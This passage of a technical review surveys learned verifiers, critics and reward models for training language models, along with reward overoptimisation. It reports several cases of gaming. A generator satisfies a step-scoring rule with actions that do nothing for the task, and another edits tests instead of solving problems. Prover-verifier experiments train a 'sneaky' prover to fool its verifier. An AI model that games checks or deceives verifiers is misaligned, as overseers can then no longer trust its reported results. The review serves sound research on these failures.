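Reasoning before scoring helped a lot. The two ordinary reward models in the table raised the generator's mathematics score by less than a point, and a third made the generator worse. The trained 32-billion-parameter judge added eight points and beat the larger model that had supplied its labels.

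Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the judge needs to be considerably more capable than the generator, although the small model gained 3.6 points from judging its own work. Training the small model to judge brought no gain. Its accuracy stayed at about 57% on attempts where guessing would be right half the time, while the same training raised the larger judge's accuracy from 70% to 81%. The small model's 57% corresponds to a $J$ of only about 0.13 in Rad and colleagues' equation, so the self-judging result fits their theory that any positive $J$ can drive learning if the errors are random enough.

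The judge also had to be trained on attempts by the generator it would later grade. The researchers trained two more copies of the 32-billion-weight judge, one on attempts by a weaker Llama model and one on attempts by the stronger Qwen3-8B. Both became more accurate on the kind of attempts they were trained on, but the improvement did not carry over to the generator trained against them. Even the successful judge had learned only from attempts the generator made before its own training began. Those examples become outdated as the generator changes, a problem that jointly trained critics are meant to solve.

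A judge's accuracy on a fixed test was also a poor guide to how well a generator trained against it would perform. Reference answers raised the accuracy of Meta's trained judge to 92%, but the generator trained against it scored 43.2 in mathematics, no better than with the judge that had no references. Under the same conditions, the generator scored 37.7 with General-Reasoner's verifier and 35.7 with a rule-based verifier. This may be because those two compare only final answers, whereas Meta's judge reads the whole solution.

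For open-ended chat, Whitehouse and colleagues used a different judge, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B, which compared its own replies in pairs, in both orders, and scored each from 0 to 10. Eight replies to a prompt required 56 comparisons. Training on 1,000 prompts raised the generator's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 37.5% to 43.9%, slightly above the 43.0% it reached with the Skywork reward model. In creative writing, its win rate rose from 6.9% to 14.7%, but it reached 15.8% with Athene, another ordinary reward model. The researchers present the method as a single recipe for all kinds of task, but they tested their mathematics-trained judge only on mathematics and physics.

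### Judging whole proofs

Shao and colleagues' DeepSeekMath-V2, the proof-writing system described earlier, is the clearest success with outputs that no program can check. Besides its result on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, it reached gold-medal level on the 2024 Chinese olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

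These results show that a model can judge olympiad proofs well enough to be useful, in a field where experts usually agree on the labels. It is unclear how much the generator learned from the verifier, because the system also used critiques to revise its proofs over many rounds during the test.

### Judging single steps

An AI agent may take fifty actions before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. GRPO then gives all fifty the same advantage, and if every attempt fails, it learns nothing about which actions were sensible. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, add a separate score for each step. They use Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities instead of text. After each attempt, the model receives a log of the actions and estimates the probability $p$ that each one made progress. A step's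 advantage becomes

$$A_{\text{step}} = A_{\text{attempt}} + w\,\frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\, 0.1)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $p$ over all steps in all attempts at the task, and $w$ is a weight. If the mean and standard deviation are both 0.3, opening the fridge with $p = 0.9$ earns a credit of 2, and a pointless repeat with $p = 0$ earns −1.

The researchers trained a generator with 1.5 billion weights on two simulated environments. ALFWorld has household tasks, such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet, and in WebShop the agent has to buy a product that fits a description. At the start of training, the generator failed all eight attempts on 9 of 16 household tasks and 14 of 16 shopping tasks. Adding step scores to GRPO raised final success from 63.7% to 92.9% in unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms and from 59.1% to 72.2% in WebShop. Step scores helped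 less with two methods that already credited individual steps. With the better of the two, GraphGPO, success rose from 88.3% to 93.6% in the unfamiliar rooms and from 73.8% to 75.9% in WebShop.

A hand-written rule did worse than the learned decision model in the same role. A program could apply the rule perfectly, but the rule didn't measure progress on the task. It gave each step a score of 1 unless the action was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier one with the same result. The generator learned to satisfy it by looking around, listing its possessions and examining objects, none of which advanced the task. After 60 rounds, the generator succeeded 11% of the time in familiar rooms, compared with 37% for GRPO alone and 72% with the decision model. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large.

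Using the decision model also took extra work. In the shop, an untrained agent mostly buys the wrong product, so buying scores below average and searching scores above it. With the formula above, the generator learned to browse and to buy less often. The researchers fixed this by defining the kinds of action in that environment and comparing each action only with others of its kind, such as purchases with purchases. They also wrote a separate question for each environment and told the decision model whether each attempt had succeeded. Scoring cost less than $20 per run, so the method is practical, but results from two simulated environments and one small generator are weak evidence for the claim in the paper's title.

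### One reward for mathematics and chat

Yin and colleagues come closest to testing whether one judge can replace several. In the runs described earlier, a single preference reward model nearly matched a rule-based verifier on mathematics and did far better on chat. They also tried several ways of training on both kinds of prompt:

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
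| Chat only, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Both together, reward model for everything | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Both together, rule for mathematics | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Mathematics with rule, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat with reward model, then mathematics with rule | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Using the exact check for mathematics raised mathematics scores by one or two points but lowered AlpacaEval 2 scores by several. The two-stage runs look best overall, but they also had twice as much training.

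An answer-checker gives credit only for the final answer, and training with one on a wide range of subjects did not by itself make a model good at conversation. General-Reasoner's 4-billion-parameter model trained on 46 times as many questions as Yin and colleagues' models and scored higher on AIME (16.1). But its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.3%, about the same as that of the model trained on mathematics with a rule-based reward.

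These runs used the same Skywork reward model that added less than a point in Meta's mathematics experiment. The difference in results may be due to the models being trained. Yin and colleagues started from a base model that had not yet been trained to answer questions, and almost any reasonable reward improves such a model. Meta's starting model had already been trained with reinforcement learning by its developers, and improving it further seems to have required a judge that could work through a solution.

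### Whether open-ended tasks improve more slowly

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their view is consistent with the lack of progress on fuzzy tasks that Leike describes and with Redwood Research's impression that AI does conceptual work carelessly.

Yin and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite, since open-ended scores improved faster than mathematics scores with a learned reward. When they increased the number of chat prompts from 1,000 to 5,000, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.8% to 61.2% with no sign of levelling off, while the MATH500 score rose only from 76.4 to 79.2. The runs with more prompts also had more updates, so the extra prompts may not explain all of the improvement.

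How much this counts against a chasm depends on whether such win rates measure quality. When Yin and colleagues replaced the language model that judged the benchmark with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained model still came first, but its win rate fell from 61.2% to 21.9%. The prompts were also short requests, and a judge can assess responses to those far more easily than a research plan. A benchmark graded by a language model may not reveal slow progress on work that nobody can grade well.

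### How close these systems come to universality

Each system covers only part of what a universal verifier would have to judge, and each depends on information that someone or something else supplied:

| System | Domains tested | Source of references, rubrics or labels |
|---|---|---|
| General-Reasoner | Short answers in many academic subjects | Human-written answers from websites, with verdicts from Gemini |
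| RLPR and conditional expectation reward | The same kinds of question | The same human-written answers |
| Autorubric | Complicated instructions | Experts' criteria |
| Tencent's reward model | Everyday factual questions | Human annotators and retrieved documents |
| Meta's trained judge | Mathematics and physics | Labels from a larger language model |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Mathematical proofs | Experts' scores |
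| Step scores from a decision model | Simulated housework and shopping | Researchers' questions and the environment's report of success |
| Skywork reward model | Mathematics, science and chat | Preference comparisons |

The Skywork reward model has the broadest coverage without references or rubrics, although it is an ordinary RLHF reward model. Meta's judge was much more useful for difficult mathematics, but it was trained only on mathematics. No group in the table has built a single verifier with both Skywork's coverage and the Meta judge's usefulness on difficult mathematics.

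Most of the tests also used tasks where people, a stronger model or a simulator could already identify good outputs. None involved a business plan or a novel diet, where labels would be slow to obtain or open to dispute.

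## Training the generator and the critic together

Meta's judge learned only from attempts the generator made before its own training began. Developers can instead keep retraining the critic on the generator's latest outputs. The best strategy for the generator then changes during the run, and the critic needs its own reward, which determines what its scores measure. Researchers have rewarded critics for distinguishing the generator's outputs from an expert's, for finding faults that an outside checker confirms, and for correctly judging solutions that the same model wrote.

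### Telling the generator's outputs from an expert's

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, pair a generator with a critic called a discriminator. Given an output $y$, the discriminator estimates the probability $D(y)$ that it came from a set of real examples rather than from the generator. Let $p$ be the distribution of expert outputs for a prompt and $\pi$ the generator's distribution. Training adjusts the discriminator to maximise

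$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\log D(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log(1 - D(y))]$$

and the generator to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log D(y) - \log(1 - D(y))]$$

This version of the generator's objective comes from *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016). In the simplest version, the generator minimises what the discriminator maximises, but it then learns very little while the discriminator can still easily spot its outputs.

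Suppose that 80% of experts' letters of condolence mention a specific memory, that 20% of the generator's do, and that the letters are otherwise alike. A round of training begins with the generator writing a batch of letters, which a program mixes with an equal number of expert ones. The discriminator then trains on the mixture. The best possible discriminator for a given generator is

$$D^*(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y) + \pi(y)}$$

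so it scores a letter with a memory $0.8/(0.8+0.2) = 0.8$ and a letter without one 0.2. Finally, reinforcement learning makes the generator mention memories more often.

If the generator puts a memory in 95% of its letters, the next discriminator scores letters with a memory 0.46 and letters without one 0.8, which pushes the generator to include fewer memories. That push disappears at 80%, where every letter scores 0.5. A frozen discriminator would have kept rewarding memories until every letter had one. Retraining the discriminator protects variety, but it can also make the generator swing from one pattern to another without settling.

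### The discriminator as a learned reward

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from examples of good behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain them. The maximum-entropy version assumes that experts produce an output with probability $e^{\,r(y)}/Z$, so that higher-reward outputs are more common. Finn and colleagues put this expression in place of $p$ in the formula for the best discriminator:

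$$D(y) = \frac{e^{\,r(y)}/Z}{e^{\,r(y)}/Z + \pi(y)}$$

The generator's objective then simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \pi(y)] - \log Z$$

The first term is the expected reward and the second is a bonus for randomness, so the generator does ordinary reinforcement learning on $r$. Finn and colleagues also proved that training this discriminator fits $r$ to the expert examples by maximum likelihood. This discriminator is therefore a reward model that learns from demonstrations instead of comparisons.

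The best $r$ is $\log p(y)$ plus a constant regardless of the generator, and Finn and colleagues suggest that this independence could make training more stable. This method requires the generator's probability for each output, which a language model can supply. The reward measures how likely an expert would be to write an output, so it measures quality only as far as the experts are good.

Developers could train a language model to imitate the experts directly by maximum likelihood, since its probabilities are available. Finn and colleagues argue that a model too limited to copy the whole distribution will then cover all the experts' styles but also produce a lot of output between them that no expert would write. Adversarial training tends to produce fewer styles but more convincing examples of each.

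### Learning to reason from demonstrations

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, used inverse reinforcement learning to train models to reason from expert answers alone. The expert answers came without reasoning, and many chains of thought can lead to the same answer, so computing its likelihood would mean summing over all of them. The researchers' method, RARO, instead looks for a reward whose optimal generator makes the expert answers likely. The gradient for the reward's weights $\phi$ is

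$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert answers}}[\nabla_\phi r_\phi] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generator's answers}}[\nabla_\phi r_\phi]\Big)$$

which raises the reward of expert answers and lowers that of the generator's.

RARO's critic reads an expert answer and a generated answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns 1 for a correct pick, the generator earns 1 if the critic picks its answer instead, and each earns a smaller reward for a tie. If a tie is worth 0.55 to the critic, one of the values the researchers tried, the critic does best to pick an answer only when it is more than 55% sure. Without ties, a generator that matched the expert would leave the critic guessing, and the generator's reward would be mostly noise.

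The table gives accuracy on Countdown, where the model must make 24 from four numbers, and on DeepMath, a set of varied mathematics problems. For poetry, it gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

| Training | Countdown (1.5B) | DeepMath (7B) | Poetry (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Imitation | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
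| Rule-based verifier | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

RARO did nearly as well as training with the rule-based verifier on Countdown, where answers are easy to check, but fell almost nine points short on DeepMath, where checking an answer often means solving the problem. It still beat every other method that didn't use a verifier, including one that based the reward on the generator's own probability of the expert answer and reached 49.3% on DeepMath. The poetry result is the most relevant to a universal verifier, although it depends on GPT-5's ratings of the poems.

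The generator learned to cycle through a fixed set of tricks, because a critic trained only on current answers forgets how to spot earlier tricks. Cai and colleagues therefore drew half of the critic's training pairs from a store of all the generator's past answers. Without this store, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 35.4% on DeepMath instead of 41.3%, no better than imitation. With it, rewards stayed stable on Countdown and DeepMath. On poetry, rewards and poem quality still oscillated, though quality rose overall. RARO also needed more training steps on Countdown than the rule-based verifier did, since the critic first had to learn to judge answers.

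### Adding a discriminator to a rule-based reward

A rule can check that a program passes its tests but not that a colleague would want to read it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, therefore multiplied the two kinds of reward:

$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}[\text{the rule accepts } y] \times D(\varphi(y))$$

Here $\varphi$ extracts the features that the generator should copy from human work. An incorrect output receives zero reward, however human it looks. With an ideal discriminator, the expected reward is the generator's pass rate times a measure of how closely its features match those of human outputs. This measure reaches its maximum, one half, when the two feature distributions are the same.

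In the first experiment, models learned to repair faulty programs. Training with either the combined reward or the rule alone raised accuracy substantially, and the combined reward raised it from 50% to about 65%. But the generator trained on the rule alone tended to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to, while the combined reward led to small edits like those people make.

For stories, a language model's preference replaced the rule. Training on this preference alone produced the highest win rate against human stories, but more than half of the generated stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human ones. The combined reward raised the win rate from 2% to 22%, slightly below the rate for preference alone, and kept much more of the variety. When the generator writes too many ominous stories, the discriminator can use the tone to identify them, and the reward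 for that tone falls.

In a third task, the generator could pass by editing the tests instead of solving an arithmetic problem. It did so more than 96% of the time when trained on the rule, even with a KL penalty, but about 1% of the time with the combined reward. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. About a tenth of the demonstrations also contained edited tests. If half of the generator's passing outputs contained them, an ideal discriminator would score those outputs $0.1/(0.1+0.5)$, or 0.17, and the honest ones 0.64. By the same formula, though, cheating should have settled near 10%, so the theory doesn't fully explain the 1%. Damani and colleagues caution that the method won't always prevent cheating.

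The discriminator alone did not improve accuracy at repairing programs, which seems to contradict RARO's results. One likely reason is that RARO's critic reasons before answering and can compare the generated answer with an expert's, while this discriminator reads one output and returns a probability. When Cai and colleagues removed the critic's reasoning, RARO's score on DeepMath fell to 35.9%, about the same as imitation.

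A discriminator can also rely on a trivial difference. When Damani and colleagues gave theirs whole stories, it depended heavily on length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short. They then gave it short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead, which made training steadier and raised the reward. They report that engineering effort reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

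### Training a verifier against deliberate deception

A critic rewarded for recognising expert work may never learn what makes an answer wrong. Prover-verifier games address this by training the critic on convincing mistakes. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) describes a game between a powerful but untrusted prover and a weaker but trusted verifier. The prover argues for an answer whether or not it is right, and the verifier has to work out the right answer. The game has the desired solutions if the verifier first commits to a way of judging and the prover then responds as well as it can.

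In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to school mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, they trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions were correct. They then trained a larger model to play both a "helpful" prover, rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover, rewarded for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The next round's verifier trained on solutions from all the earlier provers, which guards against cycling, as RARO's store of past answers does.

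The sneaky prover needed more training to fool each new verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. After the first round, none of the provers trained in separate attacks managed to deceive a verifier a hundredth of their size within 8,000 steps. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable for several more rounds. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work.

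This verifier is trained using known answers, but it can still learn a shortcut. In one version, the reward prioritized being correct, for the helpful prover, or incorrect, for the sneaky prover, over convincing the verifier. Attacks then did not become steadily harder. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers quickly adopted different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. A reward that prioritized convincing the verifier worked better.

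The verifier's size also mattered. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes more easily. Using the same model as generator and verifier may therefore be a problem, although poorly chosen settings could also explain the result.

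Training for clear solutions reduced accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of problems, while a model trained only to be correct solved 80%. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) used one model to solve problems and trained a second to rewrite the solutions in a form that the verifier could check. The rewriting model kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy barely fell, from 57.0% for the solver alone to 56.9%. An ordinary prover scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that this prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may account for much of its low score. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

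### Rewarding the critic for real faults

*RLAC* (2025) reverses the roles by rewarding the generator for accurate claims and the critic for finding false ones. In its training on biographies, the generator writes about a person, the critic names one claim as likely false, and a validator checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise, the rewards are swapped.

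Only one claim gets checked, but the critic chooses which. If $\kappa$ is the critic, $c$ a criterion it proposes, and $R$ is 1 when the output meets that criterion and 0 when it doesn't, the game is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\kappa}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{c \sim \kappa(\cdot \mid x, y)}\big[R(x, y, c)\big]$$

An output meets all its criteria exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail. The generator therefore earns the same reward against a perfect critic as it would if the validator checked every criterion. A weaker critic misses some faults, so the generator earns reward for outputs that contain them.

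The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies from Qwen3-8B. Precision is the share of an output's factual claims that Wikipedia supports.

| Training | Correct claims | False claims | Precision | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

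RLAC matched exhaustive checking with less than a fifth of the checks. Precision initially dipped to 0.641 while the critic was still proposing trivial or mistaken faults.

For programs, the critic proposes a test that it predicts the program will fail. RLAC raised an instruction-tuned model's average score on coding benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, while training on a full set of tests raised it to 55.9. RLAC ran 192,000 tests during training, compared with 7.86 million for the full-set method. Much of that reduction came from using 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000, but RLAC also ran roughly a quarter as many tests per problem.

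Two further experiments on biographies, with a 4-billion-parameter model, tested how much the validator and retraining the critic contribute. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, precision ended at 0.607, slightly below the untrained model's 0.619. When they froze the critic, precision rose to 0.825, slightly above the 0.817 reached with a trained critic. But this was partly because the generator made fewer claims, and its correct claims fell from 19.6 to 17.8 per biography. With the trained critic, they rose to 21.6. On programs, a frozen critic's success rate at exposing real errors dropped from 42% to 34% in three rounds, while the trained critic's stayed above 39%.

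This is close to Christiano's proposal that one AI system should search for flaws and people should only have to confirm them. It replaces a verifier for whole outputs with a validator for single faults, which is much easier to build when the faults can be checked by consulting an encyclopedia or running a program. But there is no comparable way to check a critic's complaint that a letter of condolence is cold.

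### Rewarding critiques for the revisions they produce

A critique can also be judged by whether it helps the generator improve. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) kept the generator fixed and rewarded the critic when a revision based on its critique reached the right answer. This reward did not reliably teach the critic to judge whether solutions were correct. Depending on the exact reward, the critic became so cautious that the generator kept wrong answers, or so aggressive that the generator abandoned right ones. The critic got better at judging either correct or incorrect solutions but worse at judging the other kind, and training sometimes collapsed.

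Xi and colleagues fixed this by first training the critic only to give correct verdicts, using known answers. They then added the reward for successful revisions and kept the one for correct verdicts. With a 3-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the critic's verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, and 48.6% of the revised solutions were correct. The best competing method reached 69.3% and 46.1%.

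*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) extends the approach to tasks without known answers and trains the two models in turn. The critic writes several critiques of one draft, and the generator revises the draft once for each critique. A score then measures whether each critique was valid, whether the revision followed it, whether the targeted problem improved, and whether the revision stayed faithful. This score replaces the answer key, so any consistent error in it can mislead the critic and, through the critic, the generator.

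### One model in both roles

RARO uses the same weights for the generator and the critic, which saves memory. It scored 41.3% on DeepMath with shared weights and 39.4% with separate ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Other researchers have asked whether learning to judge makes a model better at solving problems.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a rule-based verifier labelled each one right or wrong. The model then learned to predict these labels. Its training batches had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so that it couldn't earn reward by always giving the same verdict. The table shows average accuracy at solving problems from six mathematics benchmarks.

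| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Judging only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Both in every step | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Judging first, then solving | 21.6 | 29.1 | 38.7 |
| Alternating phases | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

After training to judge, the 7-billion-weight model also wrote solutions about a quarter as long as those it wrote after training to solve. Training to solve transferred only weakly to judging. It changed the three models' accuracy at judging another model's solutions by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, while training to judge raised it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 points.

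Matching ordinary training is less impressive for the smallest model, because ordinary training barely helped it. With majority voting over 32 samples, its MATH500 score was 52.2% before training, 54.2% after learning to solve problems and 55.2% after learning to judge.

*JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger model, with 30 billion weights. After 145 training steps of judging and 105 of solving, the model averaged 79.8% on mathematics, compared with 76.1% after 250 steps of solving alone. Its outputs were also shorter, at 14,800 tokens instead of 23,400. On other subjects, such as science and coding, it averaged 78.1% instead of 73.7%.

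Training on judging alone gave 75.9% on mathematics, close to ordinary training, but did not shorten the solutions. This conflicts with the finding for smaller models. Mixing the two tasks before the solving stage worked as well on mathematics as judging first (79.7%), but worse on other subjects (75.0%). The judging stage also included solutions written by a different model, which were not used in the ordinary run, so some of the gain may have come from those solutions rather than from judging.

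All these models learned to judge from labels based on known answers. Without such labels, a model that plays both roles can learn to agree with itself even when it is wrong. If it calculates 17 × 24 as 398, it earns reward for writing 398 as the generator and for accepting it as the critic. Training then makes the two roles agree more often without correcting the answer, and the training scores don't reveal the error. The fading gains in Song and colleagues' self-filtering experiments are consistent with this.

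*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from reinforcement learning at test time. The method sorts the generator's answers, treats some as good examples, and uses a filtered set of others to update the verifier. With the verifier frozen, its error rate rose as the generator improved, and results fell on all five benchmarks. The verifier's error rate fell when both models were trained together. Joint training therefore need not lead to shared mistakes, at least over a run of that length and with the doubtful examples filtered out.

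## What happens when a generator optimises against an imperfect verifier

Training and best-of-N sampling both favour outputs that the verifier overrates, so the verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of labelled outputs can be misleading. If it badly overrates one output in a thousand, a test of 500 examples will probably include no such errors, but a run that scores 60,000 outputs may include about 60.

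### Errors that behave like random noise

Suppose that the verifier's score $P$ and an output's true quality $G$ are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is $\rho$. Reddy M and Karmakar prove that best-of-N then gains exactly $\rho$ times as much as it would with a perfect verifier. Under these assumptions,

$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;Z$$

where $Z$ is normal noise unrelated to the score. Best-of-N uses only the scores, so the noise in the chosen output still averages zero, which leaves

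$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{chosen}}] = \rho\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max(P_1,\dots,P_N)\big]$$

The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Picking the best draw with a perfect verifier gives that full gain, and picking with a verifier whose scores have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ with true quality gives half of it, or 0.88. The share is one half for any number of draws $N$. Reddy M and Karmakar measured 50.2% in a simulation with 4,096 draws.

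Extra draws can make up for a weak verifier, but many are needed. With $\rho = 0.5$, it takes about 2,900 draws to match what a perfect verifier achieves with 16. For very large $N$, the number needed to match a perfect verifier with $N$ draws grows like $N^{1/\rho^2}$, which is $N^4$ here.

This model never predicts that quality will decline as $N$ grows, however weak the verifier. The highest score rises with $N$, and an output with score $p$ has an expected quality of $\rho p$, so higher-scoring outputs are always better on average. Selection can lower quality only if outputs with very high scores are worse on average than those with slightly lower scores.

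Systematic errors can cause such a downturn. For example, a verifier may have learned from its training answers, where longer was better, to keep raising the score long after extra length has stopped helping. A small number of very large errors (a heavy-tailed distribution) can also cause one, even if they occur at random. Suppose a verifier scores every output correctly, except that it gives one in a thousand ten points too many. Its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with quality. The table shows the average quality of the chosen output, in standard deviations above the mean.

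| Draws | Perfect verifier | Normal errors, $\rho = 0.5$ | Rare large errors, $\rho = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.37 |

With 1,000 draws, there is a 63% chance that at least one output is overrated, in which case best-of-N picks an overrated one. The verifier with the much higher correlation is now the worse of the two. With many more draws, the chosen outputs would slowly improve again, because the verifier would pick the best of several overrated outputs. This would not happen if the overrated outputs were all poor.

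Correlation is also an unreliable guide to how well real verifiers perform. Reddy M and Karmakar repeated their experiment on short programs in a larger domain, where a learned verifier with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved 32% of what a perfect verifier did at 4,096 draws. Its results levelled off instead of falling as they had in the smaller domain. Language models that judged real code had a correlation of only 0.12 with test results but achieved 74% at 32 draws, because they ranked the best candidates well. Predictions based on the order of the scores instead of the ordinary correlation had a median error of about 4% for these judges.

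### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Measuring how true quality changes during optimisation would take a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimised a generator against each smaller model and tracked how the gold model scored the generator's outputs.

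The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the starting one. With the starting gold score set to 0, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method ($\beta$ is not the KL coefficient from earlier sections). Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the verifier's errors reduce it. For best-of-N, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. For reinforcement learning, quality returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance to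 the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 draws, and its predictions held when they tested it on up to 60,000. This extended the range of $d$ only modestly. The divergence for best-of-N is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so $d$, its square root, rises from 2.4 at 1,000 draws to 3.2 at 60,000. Reinforcement learning moves the generator much further, because each update starts from where the last one ended.

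Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and for reinforcement learning a single $\alpha$ fitted every size. More comparisons also helped, though the researchers found no equally simple formula for their effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues also proved a version of the no-decline result for normal or small bounded noise. They therefore attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the reward models were trained on. A KL penalty stopped the generator earlier on the same curve but didn't raise the gold score at a given distance. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

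The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality.

These studies measure how far a generator improves its score from one model at the expense of its score from another. If people and the gold model share a bias, such as overrating confident prose, the gold score will not reflect the resulting loss of quality. Gao and colleagues also caution that their generators were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the curves may not hold for more capable generators.

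### When the better judge is the worse trainer

The reward models in the 2022 study returned a number without any reasoning. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested generative reward models on short stories, which no program can check. They first trained a gold judge with 32 billion weights on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, using readers' votes to decide which story was better. On 1,000 other pairs, it picked the story with more votes 79% of the time.

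The gold judge then labelled nearly 22,000 pairs of human stories. The researchers used these labels to train two kinds of judge, each at sizes of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. Answer-only judges learned by imitation to name the better story immediately. Thinking judges reasoned first and learned through GRPO, with a reward for reaching the right verdict. On a fixed test set, the thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. The 4-billion-weight thinking judge reached 83% agreement, up from 60% before training.

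Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train generators with 0.6 to 8 billion weights by online DPO. Each generator wrote two stories for each prompt, and its judge compared them in both orders. Every ten steps, the researchers saved a sample of the generator's stories. They had the gold judge compare these samples and converted the results into Elo ratings. A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 to winning 91%.

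The table shows the best rating reached with an answer-only judge minus the best rating reached with a thinking judge of the same size.

| Generator | Judge | Lead of answer-only judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
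| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Training against the judge that did worse on the fixed test produced the better generator in seven of eight settings. The intervals account for chance in the gold judge's comparisons but not for variation between training runs.

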